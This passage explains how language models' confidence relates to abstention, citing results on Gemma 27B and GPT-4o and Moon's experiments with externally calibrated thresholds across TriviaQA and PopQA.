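Confidence influences abstention in some models. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that the open model Gemma 27B, with no threshold in its instructions, tended to abstain only when its confidence fell below about 39%. It abstained more often when the instructions set a higher threshold. But a model's behaviour can differ greatly from what the stated threshold implies. Moon cites a finding by Kumaran and colleagues that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a stated threshold of 10%.

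An engineer can instead apply the threshold outside the model. Moon asked each model, in a fresh conversation, whether its earlier answer was correct, and used the probability the model gave to "correct" as a score. Moon recalibrated the scores on labelled answers, and a program then compared them with the threshold t, so raising t could never increase coverage. At t = 50% this method did clearly better than the "I abstain" line, but the calibration had used labels from the same questions.

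When Moon calibrated the scores on one trivia collection, TriviaQA, and applied them to another, PopQA, the external threshold did worse at t = 75% than adding the "I abstain" line. Both collections contain short factual questions, but PopQA deliberately includes obscure subjects. A conformal guarantee would face the same problem. An engineer who relies on such a threshold needs to calibrate it on labelled answers to the questions users ask, and recalibrate when those questions change.
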